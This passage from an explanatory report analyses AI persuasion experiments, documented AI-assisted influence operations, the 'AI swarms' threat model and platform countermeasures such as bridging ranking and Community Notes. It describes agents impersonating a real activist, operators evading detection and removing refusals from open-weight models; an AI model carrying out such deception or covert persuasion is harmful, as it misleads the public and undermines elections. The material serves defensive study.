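Reach matters as much as wording here. A campaign that makes the post 50% more persuasive wins another 1,960 votes, as many as it would gain by showing the original to another 500,000 people. If the opposing campaign finds an equally persuasive post and reaches as many voters, the two gains cancel out.

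Repetition could add to these effects, but there is little evidence of this. In the eight-week experiment, users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasive arguments received more than twice as many as users whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views did not change more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up. Messages stronger than these brief ones might still have a cumulative effect.

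### Is there a ceiling?

There is likely a limit to how persuasive a single message can be. Increasing model size stopped making messages more persuasive once models could reliably write clear text arguing the assigned side, and a 200-word post can't hold the amount of information that seems to give models their advantage in conversation. Testing can still find more persuasive posts. But the 2024 experiments did not train models to persuade, so the limit may be higher for models that learn from measured changes of opinion.

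No one has demonstrated a limit to how persuasive conversations can become, though adding computing power looks like an inefficient way to make them more so. Each tenfold increase adds 1.6 points, so another 5 points would take more than a thousand times as much computing power. Post-training is more promising. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most effective model, prompt and training in their data, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Almost 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

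Readers' attention may limit how persuasive machine-written messages can become. In the contest with the debaters, going from 12 claims to 37 came with about 4 extra points of persuasion. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4 points would take about 114 claims. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so people would have to read about eight claims a minute, and few would read them all.

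## What have AI-assisted influence operations achieved?

Participants in survey experiments agree to read a model's message or talk to the model. An influence operation has to find its own readers, and a platform may remove it before it finds them. Four measures help compare AI-assisted operations: output (the amount of material), autonomy (how much the software did without a person deciding each step), reach (how far the material got beyond the operators' own accounts) and feedback (whether the audience's response shaped later messages).

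### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site and helped spread the invented stories of the Russian campaign Storm-1516, including the one about Zelensky's yachts. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT and replaced their names with its own. After that, a language model rewrote articles from Fox News and Russian state media, with instructions about which side to favour. The researchers could date the change because the model sometimes left notes in the published text, and one note named OpenAI's GPT-3.

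The site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time, but AI is the most likely cause of most of the increase.

Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure doesn't quite show this, because it averages how many topics each article mixes, so a site with one article purely about guns and another purely about football would score zero. The choice of subjects did change, with much more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have intended this change, or it may have resulted from copying different outlets.

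To compare persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. The margins of error account for the choice of readers but not of articles, so twenty other articles might have given a somewhat different result.

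AI therefore let the operation publish more articles that were about as persuasive as before. But these articles mostly served to make the site look like a working newsroom. The yacht story was the one that spread widely. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and members of Congress repeated it too.

The model also helped to choose what the site published by scoring each source article, and the operators presumably used those with high scores. One report of alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75 for its importance. The scores that were accidentally published came with explanations about the news value of the events, and none mentioned clicks or shares. There is no sign that readers' reactions affected the selection.

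### How investigators grade reach

Investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Its author, Ben Nimmo, is a specialist in influence operations who later joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities |
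| 3 | New communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Media beyond social platforms, such as newspapers and radio |
| 5 | Repetition by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale does not measure how many people believed a message. An operation's rating also depends on its most successful story, so one remark by a famous person can raise the rating of a campaign that everybody else ignored. None of the five OpenAI cases from 2024 described in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* rated higher than Category 2.

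### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can see what people running influence operations ask Claude for, often before any of it is public. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases of influence operations among the misuse Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Category |
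|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts, staff contracts | 4 |
| French advertising agency's fake news network | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Software for running about 1,000 fake accounts, rewritten news | 2 |
| Four people producing Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
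| Three Iranian state-aligned bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, material in six languages | 3 |
| Supportive coverage of Bangladesh's Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Posts, invented spokespeople, private conversations | 2 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Reports, UN testimony, profiles of politicians | 3 |

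The ratings are not entirely consistent. Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi stories reached anybody beyond the accounts that posted them, which fits Category 2 better than 3. The Central African operation received a 4 largely because of daily broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up and paid for. People heard the broadcasts, and local outlets repeated some of the material, but the operation did not have to convince an independent editor to broadcast on its own station.

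The French agency's network produced the most finished articles. It ran about 70 invented news sites, each paired with an account on X, and more than 250 further accounts to comment on them. Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Anthropic attributes this partly to its own early intervention, but the sites had some time to find readers, since they were already publishing by 11 September 2025, at least eleven weeks before the earliest removals in the report.

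The same network rewrote single news stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, so its operators could have compared the variants and kept the better ones, but Anthropic doesn't describe any such comparison. The agency seems to have chosen its slant to suit whoever was paying, and it designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings. Clients' interests would explain the network's articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo just as well as audience response would. The page about the country was the most shared in the network's early weeks, but Anthropic also suspects that one or more clients had an interest in Congo's conflict with Rwanda.

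The Malaysian platform did have engagement dashboards, which displayed the likes and views for each politician or other target, with figures in the millions for one senior official. But the platform's own fake accounts produced those likes and views. Operators could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and somebody requested a million for the prime minister. The dashboards could show a client that the company had delivered what it sold, but not whether Malaysians liked a message. Software that used these numbers to choose the next message would be learning from the platform's fake accounts.

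The platform also used census data and millions of voter records to plan different appeals for each of the 222 parliamentary constituencies. This targets voters by their characteristics, whereas learning from feedback would require data on how they responded to the appeals.

The operations differed much more in autonomy than in reach. In Kenya, a person decided on the messages and used the model to make batches of posts sound natural. In Bangladesh, one person with 29 Claude accounts wrote a program that repeatedly requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 descriptions of pictures. Other software turned the results into videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The operation could run with little supervision, but it queued videos at least a month ahead, so a video couldn't reflect how people had reacted to those published in the month before it.

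The MEK-linked operation came closest to combining autonomy with feedback. Its operators used an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself. The agent studied about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then held political conversations in his name with his contacts, who Anthropic believes didn't know that an AI was writing. The contacts' replies necessarily affected what the agent wrote next, and the operators used almost 52,000 archived messages to build profiles of dozens of people in Iran. But Anthropic reports no measure of whether anyone's opinion changed. Written guidance listed approved sources and forbidden words, and a committee had to approve content, so the leadership's preferences may have shaped the messages more than the audience's did.

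In the Central African Republic, the operators used Claude to score articles by the radio station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss. The criteria included political loyalty. This is also a form of selection, in which the employer chooses which authors to keep.

### Automation on Meta's platforms

Meta found generative AI in every covert network described in its August 2026 report. Some networks used it for little more than a profile picture, while others automated the production of text, images and video. A network aimed at Armenia's election made videos of invented people that matched their profile pictures. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook pages and about 10,400 followed it on Instagram.

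The commercial network in Israel that used the "Mother-Child" tactic was among the most automated. It connected its fake accounts directly to an AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post on the main accounts. But Meta gives no evidence that the operators compared comments to find out which attracted real people.

In September 2026, The New York Times reported on influence campaigns that AI agents ran from Iran, from China and for Israeli firms. The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. If many of those followers were real people, accounts run by agents can stay up long enough to gather an audience. But a follower count doesn't measure whether the audience learned or believed anything.

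Meta thinks its detection methods still work. Its investigators look for technical traces and for accounts that behave alike or depend on one another, and better writing doesn't hide those signs. Similar evidence exposed the French agency's sites, which shared hosting and once published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

But Meta bases this judgement on networks it caught, and it would have found signs in all of those whether its methods catch 90% of networks or 10%. A better test would be for specialists to run harmless fake networks without telling the investigators, then count how many the investigators find.

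### Old methods with some help from AI

The operation with the widest reach in these reports hardly used AI to write for the public. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles in foreign publications. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the highest rating it has given any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

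The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. They also used an invented persona, Mia Clark, to run the Social Research Center and hire real researchers. Antoniuk (2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*) reports that the researchers apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the center published seems to have been the researchers' own work.

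The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Peru, posing as Lima's education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as responsible for massacres. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators reported that some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. Only the operators' own reports support the claim that schools obeyed, but OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

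Some of the successes that the operators reported were events they had not caused. Their reports are therefore poor evidence of impact and, as at the Social Design Agency, a poor basis for learning what works. Even outside ratings can rely on such claims. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) explains that the company once placed another Russian operation in Category 3 because of partnerships it later judged probably fictional.

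In the Iranian case, the operators used ChatGPT both to polish long articles for editors and to write batches of social media comments, so the two uses can be compared within one operation.

| | Articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Almost 100 articles under seven false names | Batches in English and Persian |
| Where they appeared | About a dozen online publications | Social media |
| Response | One publication had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Few likes, views or replies |
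| Breakout category | 4 | 2 |

AI helped with both, so the difference in reach probably came from the publications' existing audiences. Those audiences are easy to overestimate because only some of a publication's followers read any one article. Acceptance by an outlet also doesn't always involve review by its staff. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before they appear.

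The model may have helped the operators most by producing fluent English. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that it helped them write text that legitimate outlets would publish. OpenAI considers both operations much like those that predate AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

Huo reports that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to reach more people than those built on fake accounts. Other cases from 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American arguments about technology. OpenAI found no evidence that the accounts' posts had spread meaningfully.

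False institutions don't guarantee success, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts in Israel. Lautman says it published copied research and put real researchers' names on articles they hadn't written. A journalist can expose an institution like this by telephoning one of its supposed members. The Social Research Center was harder to expose because its researchers existed.

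### The argument about AI swarms

Some researchers think these cases are a poor guide to future operations. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and remember earlier conversations. The agents would pursue a common aim but each write in its own way, so investigators could no longer find them by looking for copied text. They would join real communities, adapt to people's reactions and create a false impression that many independent people agree.

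Such a swarm would have the autonomy and feedback that most recorded operations lack. It could treat each conversation as a small test and share the result with all its agents. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo* discusses a University of Southern California study in which agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. But the study was a simulation, so no platform was deleting the agents' accounts and no real people saw the propaganda.

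The same article contrasts the study with research by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, which found that most AI material from Russian and Chinese state campaigns was crude. Some fake news sites left the instructions to the model in their headlines, and a fake Tom Cruise film circulated almost entirely among people who already shared its outlook.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), which Renée DiResta co-wrote, set out more specific expectations before most of these operations began. It predicted that language models would bring in new operators, make large campaigns cheaper, and produce messages that were more persuasive and harder to trace.

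The predictions about new operators and cheaper campaigns have held up well. One person in Bangladesh could produce hundreds of false stories, and an advertising agency could run 70 news sites. There is still no evidence that AI makes campaigns more persuasive outside experiments, and the rewritten articles on DC Weekly did no better than the copied ones. Searching for duplicate text doesn't catch articles with original wording, but operators have continued to reveal themselves through shared servers, synchronised posting and notes left in the text.

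Most AI-assisted influence operations have not found large audiences, which weakens one part of the swarm argument. If the labor of writing had been the main obstacle, operations that removed it should have reached many people. An operation also needs accounts that people trust and messages that people have a reason to pass on.

A capable swarm might earn some of that trust. Agents that spend months being helpful in a local group would be quite different from 250 new accounts commenting on unknown news sites. They could also do what Mia Clark did, such as recruiting researchers and answering their emails, for many false institutions at once. The MEK-linked operation shows that an agent can hold conversations under a real person's name, though Anthropic found no breakout from it. As of August 2026, Meta had not yet seen hostile operators use agents on a large scale. The low reach of simpler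 operations is therefore only weak evidence about swarms.

### What the detected cases cannot show

Investigators can describe only the operations they have found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. If 80 clumsy operations and 20 skilled ones were running, and investigators caught 75% of the clumsy ones and 20% of the skilled ones, skilled operations would make up about 6% of the operations found, even though they were 20% of those running.

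| | Clumsy | Skilled | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 60 | 4 | 6% |
| Undetected | 20 | 16 | 44% |

Anyone who studied only the 64 detected operations would think that skill was rare. But the example assumes that skilled operations exist, which missing evidence can't establish. Success may also make an operation easier to catch. A story that reaches members of parliament attracts journalists and fact-checkers, so a campaign with a huge audience may be harder to hide than one that influences a few hundred people.

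Anthropic also chose to publish its most notable and novel cases, which may make AI misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. Early removal, however, can make operations look less effective than they would have been if left alone, because an operation that Anthropic stopped before launch had no chance to reach anyone.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it has to rely on platforms and public sources to learn how it spread. Meta sees the posts but not always how the operators made them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) points out that operators may use several companies' models. They can also run an openly available model on their own computers, where no AI company sees the requests.

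Operators' use of audience feedback is particularly easy to miss. Anthropic might see operators paste engagement figures into Claude and ask for better versions, so the lack of such a case among its nine is mild evidence that the practice is uncommon on Claude. It is almost no evidence about operators who train their own models on clicks. None of the cases from Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI documents the full sequence of measuring a real audience's response to several messages and using the result to choose or write the next ones.

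Comparing independent investigations could give a rough estimate of how many operations remain hidden. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose one company finds 30 operations, another finds 20, and six appear on both lists. The first company found six of the second's 20, or 30%, so its own 30 may be about 30% of all operations, for a total of about 100.

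This works only if the companies search separately and every operation is about equally easy to find. In practice, companies share leads. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and such tips put the same operation on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Operations that leave obvious traces are also more likely to appear on both lists, which has the same effect. To get a useful estimate, companies would have to record which operations they found without a tip.

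## What could weaken the selection of manipulative messages?

If some influence operations go undetected, platforms can't rely only on removing operators one at a time. They can also change the process that operators exploit: what the feed rewards, how easily people copy messages, how much operators learn from people's responses, and who can produce variants cheaply.

### Ranking by agreement across divides

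Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. An ordinary recommender system gives each user the items closest to their own position, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out, whereas bridging rewards agreement between positions. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a very simple score:

bridging score = the lower of the two groups' approval rates

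Suppose the town with the swimming pool divides equally into critics and supporters of the council.

| Post | Critics who approve | Supporters who approve | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with the caption about offices | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Council minutes | 35% | 40% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Question about the site | 40% | 30% | 35% | 30% |

The photograph ranks first by average approval but last by bridging score. Pleasing more critics would not raise its bridging score, because that score depends on the supporters' approval.

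Authors might try to game the score with vague statements that each side can read in its own way. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity* found no sign that vagueness helped in four sets of votes from Pol.is, a site where people vote on one another's statements. False claims that suit both sides are a more serious problem, because bridging measures agreement rather than truth. For example, a rumour that a foreign investor forced the closure would give critics a scandal and supporters an excuse for the council. An operator searching for high bridging scores would look for framings that get past both groups' doubts, so the surviving manipulative messages could be more persuasive than the angry ones they replaced.

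### Experiments on real feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; results published in *Science* in 2025) tested a change to feed ranking aimed at hostile political posts. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down some participants' feeds and added more such posts to other participants' feeds.

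Participants who saw fewer such posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds stayed the same, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. Changing the feeds also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues detected no effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, though a larger study might have found a small one.

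In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

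Two of the five alternatives had significant effects on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news from reliable outlets. The alternative most like the swimming-pool example replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Its estimated effect was in the same direction but not significant.

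Platforms lost little user time. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups that received added news or posts challenging political stereotypes.

These experiments measured feelings about political opponents, not whether manipulative messages spread or persuaded anyone. A study reported in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) came closer to measuring persuasion. Researchers cut more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users' exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over three months and found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the media or polarization.

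In all these experiments, people were still writing posts for the ordinary feed. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changes its ranking for everyone, because people would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but they might also learn to imitate constructive posts without becoming more honest.

### Reforms on simulated platforms

Simulations can change the feed for everybody at once. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model to simulate 500 users who could post, repost and follow other users. The researchers tested deliberately extreme versions of six reforms.

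| Reform | Main result | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showing strangers' posts in order of time | Followers and reposts much less concentrated | Stronger link between extreme views and influence |
| Demoting heavily reposted posts | Followers and reposts somewhat less concentrated | No clear harm |
| Showing more posts from the other party | Little change | No clear harm |
| Promoting empathetic and reasoned posts | Weaker link between extreme views and influence | Attention slightly more concentrated |
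| Hiding repost and follower counts | Little change | More reposting and following |
| Hiding users' biographies | Little change | Attention slightly more concentrated |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic design of social media, since they appeared even without a complex recommender system. But half of each simulated feed consisted of strangers' posts chosen for their popularity, so the original platform had a form of engagement ranking. The correlation between extreme views and followers was also weak to begin with, averaging 0.11.

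Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, simulated 13,835 users to find ways of drawing attention to reliable news. Adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raised reactions to news from 0.027 to 0.227 per user per round. Putting the same two posts near the top raised the figure to 1.618. This suggests that a platform could promote reliable information without adding much of it. However, the model received all 40 posts at once, so it may favor the top of the list more or less than a person would. The researchers compared the effect of adding news with results from a human experiment, but had no similar check for moving news to the top.

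### Making messages harder to copy

Forwarding limits can reduce the spread of any message, regardless of its content. Suppose one in ten people who receive a rumour forwards it to 15 others. Its fitness is 1.5, so it spreads. If the app limits each person to five recipients, its fitness falls to 0.5 and it dies out.

WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at a time worldwide in 2019. In April 2020, it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already gone through a chain of at least five forwards, and soon reported that forwarding of such messages had fallen by 70%. This before-and-after figure comes from the company itself and doesn't show how many of the messages were false. Forwarding limits also slow true warnings. Users can get around them by forwarding repeatedly or pasting the text into a new message, and a single chat may be a group with hundreds of members.

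Removing reshared posts from the feed is a stronger measure. Researchers working with Meta did this for some Facebook users during the 2020 US election. These users saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Before people share an article, an app can ask whether they have read it or whether its headline is accurate, and still leave the choice to them. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments in 2022 and found that accuracy reminders reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. The reminders cost little, but users may learn to ignore them, and people running fake accounts can ignore them from the start. They also do little against the photograph captioned "Last summer?", because it contains no claim that a reader could check.

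### Do Community Notes arrive in time?

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The central formula is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Software estimates the numbers on the right from millions of ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. The score normally has to reach 0.40.

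The calculation also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the effect is like adding about nine ratings with no support:

helpfulness = average support × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

Average support means how favourably people rated the note, after the software adjusts for how generously they rate and for their viewpoint. A note with average support of 0.6 scores 0.32 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 18. This stops a few friends from publishing a bad note, but also delays good ones. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that passed the other main tests had enough average support and lacked only ratings. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post.

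In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such delays. They tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 and compared the 6,757 that received public notes with weighted averages of similar posts that did not. The second column below is derived from their figures.

| Time until the note appeared | Share of reposts still to come | Cut in those reposts | Cut in all reposts |
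|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Overall, notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposting came before the note. Posts that got early notes may have differed in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that speed alone made the difference.

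Software can write Community Notes faster, but people still have to rate them. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the median time to a verdict was about six hours for both. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of past data, among notes published under both this rule and X's current system, the rule published them a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

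Fact-checking replies arrive much sooner than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of the misleading posts it studied got a fact-checking reply within two hours. A platform could use these replies to decide which posts to review first, though influence operators could plant similar replies under accurate posts.

Most false posts may never get a note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found notes on only 6.9% of the posts it identified as making false claims about the US midterms. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Meta's notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta began testing notes in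 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. It said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July, but *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) objects that such totals are little evidence of whether the notes work.

Requiring agreement makes notes harder for one party to control but also makes them less likely to appear on divisive claims. The simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that coordinated raters can also keep helpful notes from appearing.

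### Finding fake crowds

Fake likes and replies can get a dull post a larger audience, so removing them makes the feedback signal more accurate. Investigators used to find many groups of fake accounts by looking for copied text or simultaneous posts. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models make these signs easy to avoid. Text detectors are also unreliable on short posts. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts also vary their timing and imitate the language of real communities.

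*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines weak evidence from many posts. Grimme inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, tested several detectors on them, and added up the best detector's results by user, topic and period. The method found clear patterns in artificial campaigns whose authorship was already known.

AI-written posts are easier to detect in groups than one at a time. Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 60 of those and 990 human posts, so only about 6% of the flagged posts are AI-written. But in a burst of 50 posts on one topic, it would flag about 5 if people wrote them all and about 30 if a model did. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to one another, that difference is much too large to be luck.

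When Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election, he found increasing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because nobody knows for certain who wrote the posts, and honest people also use AI to write. Operators could respond by mixing in human text or spreading a campaign over more topics and weeks, which would make the campaign harder to detect but also less concentrated.

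Real crowds can look coordinated too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that shared emotions and identities can make people post in similar ways at the same time. Fifty parents who write about the swimming pool on the night of a council meeting might resemble a fake network. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do, and on data newer than their training data. A platform could also stop counting suspicious reactions before it suspends anyone, so that a mistake would do less harm to an honest person.

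### Hiding or delaying the numbers

Platforms could also limit the feedback that operators learn from. Delaying results would slow the fastest learners most. In the earlier example, an automated operator with a million views an hour could finish a test in half an hour. A 24-hour delay would make each cycle about 49 times as long. The residents' group, working by hand, would need 80 hours instead of 56, only 1.4 times as long.

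Hiding only the public counts would do less, because authors could still see figures for their own posts. It would stop operators from seeing which of their rivals' posts did well, and contractors from impressing clients with fake likes. But operators could still count replies or visits to a website, and scammers could count payments.

Researchers would lose a great deal without access to engagement counts. Slaughter and colleagues, for example, needed them to record each post's views, likes, replies and reposts every five minutes. Li and colleagues note that platforms are already restricting researchers' access to data. Honest authors would suffer too. A small charity might no longer know which safety warning people noticed, while a rich campaign could pay for surveys instead. A platform could reduce the harm by giving full data to approved researchers and delayed totals to everyone else.

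### Banning operators from language models

AI companies can reduce the supply of variants by closing the accounts of people who run influence operations. Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and their investigations have also revealed plans and networks that social media platforms might have missed. But an operator can move to another company or open new accounts. The person in Bangladesh had 29.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, further limit what these bans can do, because an operator can run one privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment showed that a fairly small model is enough for short political messages, and El and Zou trained theirs on a single graphics processor.

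Bans may matter more for operations that need a leading model's abilities, such as the ability to keep up long conversations under many identities. They also burden legitimate users. A company that refused to help with any political persuasion would turn away parties and charities as well as covert operators, and one that looks for covert operators has to monitor what its customers write.

### European law

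The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor and shows whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Platforms need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements.

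Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. This took a testing tool away from honest parties as well as manipulative ones. Covert operators can get around such restrictions, as the network in France and Spain did with its patriotic pages.

The Digital Services Act covers unpaid posts too. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate from recommender systems and fake accounts. They must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

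In December 2024, the Commission began investigating how TikTok handled risks to elections, after a court annulled the first round of Romania's presidential election. A year later, it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access. None of those breaches concerned the ranking of posts. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system to cover the planned switch to a Grok-based system.

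Enforcing the rules on ranking is harder than checking whether an archive works. The Act doesn't prescribe a ranking formula, and regulators have to show that a platform did too little about a risk whose size researchers still dispute. A platform can also satisfy the profiling rule by offering a feed that hardly anyone uses.

### Who chooses the new goal?

Any new ranking goal would reduce the reach of some lawful speech. A demoted post stays online, but if nobody can find it, its author may see little difference from deletion. One of the eight features in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment was opposition to cooperation between parties, yet a politician may have good reasons to reject a compromise. Their rule applied only to posts with at least four features, so it would not affect a post whose sole feature was rejecting a compromise, but it could still affect posts by people who are angry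 for good reason.

Bridging can also disadvantage people whose views neither main group shares. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) against treating a society's divisions as a single scale. *Two Fault Lines* points out that the designers decide how many kinds of disagreement the formula can detect. In a country that divides by language, religion and party, a note could win approval from both main parties and still mislead readers about a religious minority. The Board recommended extreme caution in such countries. Meta's June 2026 reply, *Community Notes PAO*, promised to consider the Board's criteria but did not commit to a fixed list of countries to exclude.

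Keeping engagement ranking is also a choice about whose speech spreads, and a chronological feed favours people who post often. Critics of a new ranking goal therefore need to show that it is worse than the existing one, not just that it isn't neutral.

Platforms could let users choose how their feeds are ranked. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. A single default would disappoint many people. But giving users the choice may not change what authors write if the most active part of the audience stays with engagement ranking. Users might also choose to see less from political opponents, whose posts became rarer in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed based on stated preferences.

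Companies have the data to design a better ranking goal, but they have a financial interest in engagement. Governments could overrule them, though a ruling party might label criticism of itself as divisive. A more limited law could require platforms to publish their ranking goals and let independent researchers test the effects, without letting officials decide which opinions to promote. Users and voters would then have better evidence for objecting to a bad goal, though companies could still choose one.
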